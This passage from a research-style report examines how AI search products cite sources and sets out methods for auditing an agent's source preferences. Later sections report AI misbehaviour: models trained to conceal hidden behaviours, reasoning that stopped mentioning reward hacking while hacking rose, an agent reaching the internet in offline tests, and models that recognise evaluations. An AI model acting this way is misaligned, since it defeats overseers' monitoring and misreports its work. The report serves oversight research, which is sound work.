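Chen and colleagues also sorted the sources for 300 queries about consumer electronics. Social media and forums made up 34% of Google's results but only about 1% to 11% of the AI systems' citations. This fits the low scores for social media sites in Song and colleagues' matched comparisons, although Chen and colleagues did not control for content.

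### More varied across the web, narrower for each user

Zhang and colleagues found that AI engines spread their citations more evenly than search engines do, while Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Mini spread them less evenly than Google News. Both used the Gini index, which is 0 when every domain receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few receive nearly all of them:

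G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of domains, xᵢ is the number of citations to domain i, and x̄ is the average per domain.

Zhang and colleagues pooled every kind of site across all their queries, while Minici and colleagues looked mainly at news and calculated the index separately for each topic. The two methods can give opposite results for the same engine. If an engine cited one site per question but a different site each time, its pooled index would be 0, even though each user saw only one source. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on a page of ordinary search results, so AI engines could easily draw on a wider range of sites overall while showing each user fewer.

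The differences were also modest. Only GPT-4o-Mini had a significantly higher index than Google News, and only three of the six AI engines differed significantly from Google or Bing.

The index also rises when a system cites many sites just once. If ten outlets receive ten citations each, the index is 0. Adding ten more outlets with one citation each raises it to 0.41, even though readers now have more outlets to choose from. This explains why Perplexity had a higher index than Google in Yang's results (0.77 against 0.69) despite relying less on its top 20 outlets. Perplexity cited 1,430 news outlets and Google only 881. OpenAI's models were the most concentrated on both measures, with Reuters alone receiving 22.8% of their news citations.

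### Left of centre, but right of Google News

The political results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different measures. Yang scored outlets on a fixed scale based on whether Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter. Minici and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings to measure how the systems' citations differed from those of Google News. A system can cite mostly centrist and left-leaning outlets and still lean further right than Google News, as GPT-4o-Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

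Neither result shows that a model would choose a left-leaning outlet over an equally suitable right-leaning one, because the citations also depend on which articles the search returned. Yang acknowledges that we can't tell from citations how much is due to the model and how much to the search engine. Khan and colleagues' experiments with swapped names are better evidence of the model's own preferences.

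Quality scores depend heavily on who does the rating. Claude's sources were slightly less factual than Google News's according to Media Bias/Fact Check, but more reliable according to a list that Wikipedia's editors maintain. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemini's credibility score was low largely because Wikipedia, which accounted for 41% of its rated citations, scored −0.9 on a scale from −10 to +10.

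Yang also compared answers that users preferred with those they rejected. Neither the quality nor the political lean of the cited news outlets had a significant effect on which answer users chose. Training a model on votes like these would therefore provide little direct reward for citing better outlets.

### Differences between companies

Models from the same company cited very similar news outlets in Yang's data, with similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.99, compared with 0.11 to 0.58 for models from different companies. Shared training could produce this pattern, but a shared search index or shared instructions could too.

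Two products from one company can also differ sharply in how often they cite a particular source. In *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of two million citations, Google's AI Overviews made 97% of the 23,908 citations to third-party LinkedIn pages, and Google's Gemini made none.

Business agreements may also affect how prominently a system features an outlet. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships, and found that GPT-4o-Mini ranked them higher and gave them more space than the other systems did. This could be because of training or because the partners' content is easier to retrieve. A partnership doesn't guarantee prominence, since *The Guardian*, which announced one in February 2025, was less prominent in the models' answers than on Google News.

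### From one version of ChatGPT to the next

*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser, including ChatGPT's queries and the pages it found. The study covered four versions between March and July 2026.

| Version | Queries per answer | Main pages found | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
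| 5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| 5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 73.5 | 7.8 |
| 5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23.5 | 6.5 |

Only 5.3 and 5.5 received the same 80 questions, with 20 runs of each, so comparisons with the other two are rough. Still, searching varied much more than the number of citations. Amani and colleagues saw a similar pattern over time in donated conversations, and suggest that companies change how their systems select citations more slowly than how they retrieve pages. But the number of citations could stay steady even if the sites cited changed completely.

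The language of the queries changed too. For Chinese questions, version 5.2 searched in both Chinese and English 97% of the time, while versions 5.3 and 5.5 searched only in English in about two thirds of runs. This change could move citations towards English-language sites even if the model evaluated sources as before.

How often a model searches also affects which sources it cites. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, asking for sources raised GPT-5.4-mini's search rate from 12% to 88%. Across the models tested through APIs, it raised the share of citations to government and public bodies by 11.6 percentage points. *Sources of Truth* attributes much of this shift to the models searching more often, rather than to a change in how they selected sources. An update that made a product search more often could have the same effect.

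Citations also vary when no update has been announced. Of all the pages version 5.5 found for a question over 20 runs, 44.5% appeared in only one run, so comparing one answer from before an update with one from after it reveals little. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) measured how much the differences in citations between pages of the same website persisted over time. For ChatGPT, two-week periods shared 40% of this variation when they were two weeks apart, but only 14% when they were ten weeks apart.

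Promptwatch, a company that tracks chatbots' answers for marketers, found that the number of sources per ChatGPT answer fell around 4 March 2026, when GPT-5.3 launched (*ChatGPT Citation Drop After GPT-5.3*, 2026). The number fell across all the ChatGPT models it followed. A change to a shared search system or shared instructions would explain this more simply than retraining every model at the same time.

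Trade-press reports from later in the year describe changes in which sites ChatGPT cites. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that government health sites, research sites and regulators rose in its US citation rankings while explainer sites fell. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reports that citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while their Google rankings held steady. The steady rankings are evidence against lower Google rankings as the cause, but changes to ChatGPT's queries, its instructions or its other suppliers of search results could still have caused the drops.

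### Why did ChatGPT stop citing Reddit?

A sharp change in August 2026 shows how hard it is to identify a cause. On 6 August, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT for paying users. In the announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, OpenAI promised a model "more reliable with facts" and "more focused answers" but didn't mention any websites.

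Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* sets out what Promptwatch recorded next:

| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 18 July to 7 August | Reddit received an average of 3.83% of citations |
| 8 August | Queries restricted to one site rose from 0.37% to 16.8% of all queries, and Reddit's share fell to around 2.5% |
| 14 to 17 August | Reddit's share averaged 0.52% |

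The timing gives some support to a link between the new site-restricted queries and the first fall in Reddit citations. But the share of these queries stayed roughly level after 8 August, so they don't explain the much larger fall six days later. The falls alone don't show that OpenAI trained the model to distrust Reddit.

Reddit's share could also have fallen because ChatGPT cited more pages from other sites. Searchable's *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* (2026) reports that the number of pages ChatGPT listed as consulted rose from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer on 8 August, but leaves open whether ChatGPT was reading more or only disclosing more. If citations rose in the same proportion and none of the new ones went to Reddit, its share would have dropped from 3.83% to about 2.0%. This could explain the first fall but not the second.

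The search results might have changed instead. A similar fall came after Google stopped returning up to 100 results per request in September 2025. Kevin Indig, an adviser at the software-review company G2, argued that outside data suppliers, including those OpenAI buys results from, probably lost access to the lower-ranked results where Reddit threads often appear. In August 2026, Reddit's citations also fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its AI Mode, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). So part of the cause may lie outside OpenAI, although ChatGPT's fall was far steeper. Promptwatch couldn't rule out a fault in its own data collection.

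New instructions could also have prompted the new queries. OpenAI hides ChatGPT's system prompt, and Willison found no relevant change in a collection of leaked prompts. He suspects that the search tool now has a separate setting for domains. If so, a change to the tool could have prompted the queries.

By contrast, the search-marketing company Dejan (2026) found that none of its 371 queries through OpenAI's developer interface on 8 August named a site this way. Dejan suggests that the product or the wording or mix of prompts could explain the gap. The model may also have differed, since all of Dejan's August queries came from GPT-5.5.

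Dejan's longer record does show a change between versions. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 restricted 5.9% and 5.3% of their queries to particular sites, but GPT-5.5 restricted only 0.15%. The drop appeared with both types of prompt the company used. Post-training could have caused it, but so could a different search tool or different hidden instructions in the developer interface.

### The access that would identify a cause

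OpenAI could separate these explanations by testing the versions of the model from before and after the update. It could first give both versions the same instructions and the same saved search results, including Reddit threads. If the newer version chose Reddit less often, the change would have to come from the model, not the search engine.

That test would miss any change in the queries, because the search results are fixed in advance. A second test would let each version of the model write its own queries and search a saved copy of the index with the same tool. OpenAI could then keep one version of the model and change only the instructions, the tool or the index. Suppose Reddit received 3.8% of citations with the old model and setup, 3.6% with only the model replaced, and 0.6% with only the tool replaced. The tool would be the main cause of the drop, even if OpenAI had released it with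 a newly trained model. Each test would need many runs because ChatGPT's results vary widely.

OpenAI would also need successive checkpoints from a single training run to attribute a change to post-training, because two product versions may be built on different pretrained models.

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o fixed extracts and asked it to rank products or services. For queries about well-known brands, an average of 16% of the items it ranked appeared in none of the extracts, so the model was also drawing on prior knowledge. Swapping two names throughout the extracts moved items by an average of 2.6 places for well-known brands and 4.6 for obscure ones. They conclude that the model relies more on prior knowledge for familiar names. But shuffling the order of the extracts alone moved items by 2.3 and 4.2 places respectively, so much of the difference may come from less stable rankings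 of obscure names.

Researchers could run such a test on successive models through the developer interface, but the results might not apply to ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues ran each question 20 times through that interface and collected five pages of Google results, but the two sources together included only 26% to 28% of the pages that ChatGPT cited. Two of their ChatGPT sessions also switched to a different model partway through without notice, so the model being tested can change during a study.

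## How to audit an agent's search behaviour

When ChatGPT stopped citing Reddit, outsiders could see some of its queries and citations, but they couldn't rerun the same searches on the earlier model. An audit of an agent's search behaviour needs both a record of what the agent did and a way to repeat it under controlled conditions.

Search records are suited to auditing an agent because software carries out every query and page request. A developer can log these actions, count them and replay the same task with another version of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists actions and outputs among the evidence people can use to judge this. An agent may give a false reason for trusting a magazine, but a complete log will still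 show whether it opened the magazine's page.

Developers can also search old records for something they didn't know to look for at the time. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude had reached the open internet in four cybersecurity tests that were meant to be offline. Anthropic scanned a larger set of transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Developers could scan for domain names in the same way to count how often an agent names or opens each site.

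Reading records by hand is much slower. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators checked 20 trajectories, which averaged about 155 actions and 286 claims each. One pass through all 20 took 25 to 50 hours. People can check a sample, but software has to do most of the counting.

### From a log to a controlled test

Suppose an auditor suspects that search training has taught an agent to favour Orvane over Teldry, the two invented shops from the experiment proposed earlier. The auditor starts by recording the agent's trajectories on realistic requests. A useful record includes the model version, the system prompt, every query, the full ordered list of results for each query, the text of each opened page as the model received it, and the final answer.

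The record should also include the results the agent ignored, because an agent can't choose a source it never saw. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026), which studies agents searching for a particular paper, separates wrong answers in which the agent opened the right paper from those in which the paper appeared in the results but the agent never opened it. The study's logs kept only excerpts of some tool responses, so the researchers could count events but not reconstruct everything the agent had read.

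Next, the auditor saves the result lists and the pages they link to, and gives the agent these copies instead of live search, so that any change in its choices can't come from a change in the results. The saved lists should come from several versions of the agent, or from queries the auditor wrote, because lists collected by one version would reflect that version's search habits.

The auditor then rotates each list and swaps the source labels, as Song and colleagues did, so that Orvane's name and address also appear on Teldry's product, and Teldry's on Orvane's. Each pair of products takes four runs. If the agent can open pages, the auditor must also swap the names and links on those pages, because a page that named both shops would muddle the results and might reveal the test to the agent.

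The auditor repeats these runs on checkpoints from before and after search training, with the same prompt and sampling settings. If the earlier checkpoint chooses the product labelled Orvane 52% of the time and the later one 61%, the training between them probably caused the nine-point rise. Checkpoints from partway through would show when the rise happened. A rise during SFT would suggest that the teacher's trajectories caused it, and a rise during RL would suggest the reward or the training environment.

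Finally, the auditor checks whether the preference has spread to domains outside the training data, such as hotels or news for an agent trained on shopping.

As in the second test proposed for ChatGPT, the auditor also lets each checkpoint search a saved copy of the index and counts the queries that name a shop. This step is needed because frozen lists can't show whether the agent's queries have changed.

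### How many choices are enough?

An agent with no preference would choose the Orvane label 50% of the time. To detect a true rate that differs from this by d, an auditor needs about this many independent choices:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is 0.5. The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a true rate of 55%, d is 0.05 and n is about 785. With that many choices, an agent with no preference would score between 46.5% and 53.5% in 95% of audits. Detecting a ten-point difference takes about 196 choices, and detecting a 2.5-point difference takes about 3,140.

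Comparing two checkpoints takes more data because both rates are uncertain. Detecting a five-point difference requires about 1,570 choices from each checkpoint, or 3,140 in total.

These figures assume that every choice is independent, but runs of the same request are usually similar. If the auditor takes m choices from each request and the correlation between them is r, the required number of choices grows by this factor:

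1 + (m − 1)r

The table shows the effect for some invented values of r.

| Choices per request (m) | Correlation (r) | Factor | Choices to detect 55% against 50% | Requests needed | Choices per checkpoint when comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.0 | 785 | 785 | 1,570 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1,021 | 256 | 2,041 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1,492 | 373 | 2,983 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 2,905 | 291 | 5,809 |
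| 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4,318 | 432 | 8,635 |

Running the same requests more times can't fully replace adding new ones. If results from repeated runs of the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the auditor needs at least 236 different requests, however many times the agent repeats each one.

Swapping labels can reduce the sample size the auditor needs. An agent that always picks the product with the better description will choose the Orvane label in exactly one of the two versions. The correlation between those two choices is negative, so the factor falls below 1. Running both checkpoints on the same requests can also reduce the sample size. The auditor therefore needs a small pilot to estimate r before choosing how many requests to run.

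Song and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of whole requests and recalculated the ratings each time. This keeps related choices together, so repeated runs of one request don't make the result look more certain than it is. An auditor who tests 20 sources at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the agent has no preferences. To account for this, Song and colleagues set their threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the preferences they reported for each model and domain would be false.

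### DeepTRACE and the audit of finished answers

Most published audits start from the answer instead of the search. In one of the most detailed, *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to public AI search products from OpenAI, Perplexity, You.com, Microsoft and Google. They used 168 questions about debates, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The results date from 27 August 2025, so they describe older versions of these products.

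The team split each answer into statements, then built two grids with statements on one side and listed sources on the other. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other which sources support it. The citation measures come from comparing the two. The table gives the eight measures and the results for two "deep research" modes, which search at length and write a report.

| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5 | Perplexity |
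|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Answers to debate questions that lack points for or against | 54.7% | 63.1% |
| Overconfident answers | One-sided answers with the highest confidence rating | 15.2% | 5.6% |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help to answer the question | 87.5% | 22.5% |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the answer never cites | 0.0% | 57.5% |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5% | 97.5% |
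| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support the statements | 87.5% | 5.5% |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 79.1% | 58.0% |
| Citation thoroughness | Supporting sources that the answer cites, counted for each statement | 87.5% | 9.1% |

Ordinary AI search products also gave one-sided answers to debate questions, between 49% and 90% of the time depending on the product, and their citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 68%. In one example, GPT-5's deep research mode was asked about the same debate from opposite sides and gave one-sided answers both times.

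These figures depend heavily on an automated judge, GPT-5, which made most of the judgements, including about 80,000 checks of whether a source supported a statement. On samples of 100, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.72 for confidence and only 0.62 for factual support. GPT-5 also came from the same company as the system that scored best on most measures, an overlap that an independent repeat could avoid. The team left out about 15% of the source pages because it could not retrieve them.

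Some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. An average Perplexity report had 30 statements and about six citations, of which three or four should have been accurate. Yet nearly all of its relevant statements supposedly lacked support from any listed source. Both can be true only if most of the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements. The paper also gives two figures for Gemini's citation accuracy, 50.3% and 40.3%. The broad finding that citations often fail to support the text seems more reliable than the exact ranking of products.

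Perfect citation scores wouldn't rule out a source preference. An agent that read only the manufacturer's pages about a vacuum cleaner could cite each page accurately and support every claim. DeepTRACE would flag the answer as one-sided only if the question was a debate question, and it couldn't show whether the model, its queries or the search engine had left out a magazine's test of the vacuum cleaner.

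### Following the evidence an agent never read

Several teams have begun to audit how an agent works as well as what it answers. *TRACE* (2026) warns of a "high-score illusion" when researchers grade only final results. *MiroEval* (2026) scores the breadth of an agent's search separately from its report, and checks whether the main findings from the search match those in the report. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares agents that use the same retriever. People had already marked which documents were relevant to each question, so the researchers didn't need another model to judge whether an agent had failed to find evidence or failed to use it.

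*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the documents an agent reads differ from those it could have read. It scores each document in a fixed pool from −1 to +1 for how strongly it opposes or supports a claim. Suppose a pool holds ten documents scored +1 and ten scored −1, so the average is 0. If the agent opens four supporting documents and one opposing one, the average of what it read is +0.6. Its report might describe all five accurately and still mislead the reader.

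An auditor can correct for this by giving more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to open. In this example, suppose the agent had a 40% chance of opening each supporting document and a 10% chance of opening each opposing one. Each supporting document then gets a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and the opposing one gets 1/0.1, or 10. The four supporting documents have a total weight of 10, equal to that of the opposing one, so the corrected average is 0. The full method also uses predicted scores for unopened documents and adjusts for the chance that the agent stopped searching early.

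The team tested the method on 200 medical questions, using pools totalling 3,169 studies. Two models searched each pool with the documents in three different orders. The correction brought estimates 9.2% closer to the pool's true average and made them 39.4% less sensitive to whether supporting or opposing studies came first. On a publicly available research agent, the improvements were 60.1% and 87.2%, though that test covered only 36 questions.

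The method needs a record of how likely the agent was to choose each document, which ordinary logs don't include. An auditor could estimate these probabilities by rerunning the agent many times on the same list. But if the agent would never open some documents, no weighting can recover their contents. Xiao and colleagues then report a range instead of a single figure. For example, if the agent would never open a quarter of the pool, the range is 0.5 wide on the scale from −1 to +1.

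Correcting skewed evidence does not explain why it was skewed. If the correction works, two checkpoints with opposite reading habits will produce the same corrected average. An auditor who wants to know what training changed should therefore compare the documents each checkpoint opened from the same pool.

Xiao and colleagues also show how to separate two causes of a skew, which documents the agent chooses and when it stops. They ran the same questions with documents chosen either by the agent or at random, and with runs ended either by the agent or at a fixed limit. A source audit could use the same design. If Orvane's advantage disappears when every run has the same length, the agent was probably stopping as soon as it found Orvane's page.

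### Looking for a preference nobody has named

These tests assume the auditor already suspects a particular source. Research on hidden objectives deals with the harder case, in which the auditor knows only that a model may have some unwanted tendency.

To test this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models in *AuditBench*, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and invented citations. Two of each four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Further training taught all the models not to admit to it. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

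The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many different opening passages for the target model to continue as plain text, without the usual chat format. Tools that examined a model's internal activity helped less. One that changed this activity to try to make the target more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

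Different tools found different behaviours. Summaries from Petri, an automated system that tests a model in a range of scenarios, raised successful audits for excessive deference to users from 17 of 64 to 41, but lowered those for a behaviour related to animal welfare from 60 to 37.

The investigator found it harder to identify behaviours learned from example conversations than those learned from documents. This matters for search agents because SFT on a teacher's trajectories also trains a model on examples. However, the AuditBench models did not search, and their developers had trained them to hide something. An accidental preference for a shop may be easier to find, especially if the auditor can scan the logs for overrepresented sites and run label-swap tests on only those sites.

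### Justified preferences and answers from memory

A better record can justify favouring a source, as with the magazine in the vacuum cleaner example, so a skew doesn't prove that anything is wrong. A label swap alone can't show whether the source's record justifies the skew.

Before the audit, the developer should state which preferences it considers legitimate and why. It might accept a preference for peer-reviewed papers but not for one hotel booking site over another. Audits can also count choices that are harder to defend, such as picking an item that meets fewer of the user's requirements.

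A preference can also be missing from the search record, since an agent that remembers Halden as the quietest brand might recommend it without searching. If the agent does search, its queries reveal some of this influence. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) traces each word in a query to the first place it appears, checking the user's request, then earlier queries, then retrieved documents. It attributes any remaining words to the model's memory. If the user never mentioned Halden and the name appears in the first query, it must have come from the model or its instructions.

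The method will miss some names that the model recalled from memory, because any name mentioned in an earlier result counts as coming from a page. The auditor can also change a fact in the saved pages. If every page now gives the noise level as 66 decibels and the agent still answers 60, it is probably relying on memory.

### Can an auditor trust the reasoning?

An agent's written reasoning may not show why it chose a source, because training can change what a model writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google, where a penalty for reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

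*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from the Gemini safety card. Over a training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning, terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The first run was small and not part of any released model, but the same thing could happen if a developer penalised an agent for writing that it prefers a particular shop.

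The label swap avoids this problem because it relies only on the agent's choices. If changing the name changes the choice, the name had an effect, whether or not the agent mentions it in its reasoning. Auditors can still use the reasoning to get ideas for what to test.

A model that recognises a test might also change its choices. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these changes came faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour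 is hard to hide.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. In its own audit, Anthropic tried to measure whether behaviour changed by examining the model's internal activity, and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

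If a model recognises an audit and adjusts its behaviour to appear impartial, it would presumably choose sources more evenly, so an audit that finds no preference is less reliable than one that finds a strong preference. A comparison between checkpoints could also mislead if the later one recognises tests more often, because its preference could look weaker in the audit even though training had strengthened it.

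Auditors can reduce the risk by using real requests and realistic pages. They can also check whether the preference is weaker in runs where the model mentions a test, and compare test results with the agent's choices in ordinary use. Khan and colleagues also recommend auditing models under conditions close to real deployment, but their reason is that models' stated preferences often differ from their actual choices. Shopping requests probably look less like tests than security evaluation scenarios do, although this too needs checking.

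### What each level of access allows

The comparison with ordinary use requires logs, which companies often keep private. Donated conversations and the data that a chatbot's website sends to the browser can partly replace them, but these rarely show everything the model saw. Users' privacy is a good reason not to publish raw logs but a weaker reason to refuse an audit, since a company could let an outside team run agreed tests on invented requests and publish only the totals.

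| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public product or developer interface | Which sites the product cites, and whether an available model favours a label in lists the auditor supplies | Whether training caused the preference, and whether the product uses the same model and instructions |
| Full search logs | Whether a site gains its share through queries, search results, opened pages or citations, and how many real tasks this affects | Whether the site's name or its content caused the choice |
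| Checkpoints, with saved results and the original tools | Whether the preference appeared or grew between two stages of training | Which examples or rewards produced it |
| Checkpoints and training data | Whether changing the suspected examples or rewards removes the preference | Whether another model would learn the same preference |

Training data is most useful for the last step, explaining why a preference appeared once the auditor knows when it did. The auditor can count how often each site appears in rewarded trajectories and form a hypothesis, for example that the agent favours Orvane because Orvane supplied the better product in 80% of cases. To test this, the auditor can retrain a copy from the earlier checkpoint with the shop labels balanced. If the new copy still favours Orvane as strongly as the original did, the hypothesis was wrong and the cause lies elsewhere in the training.
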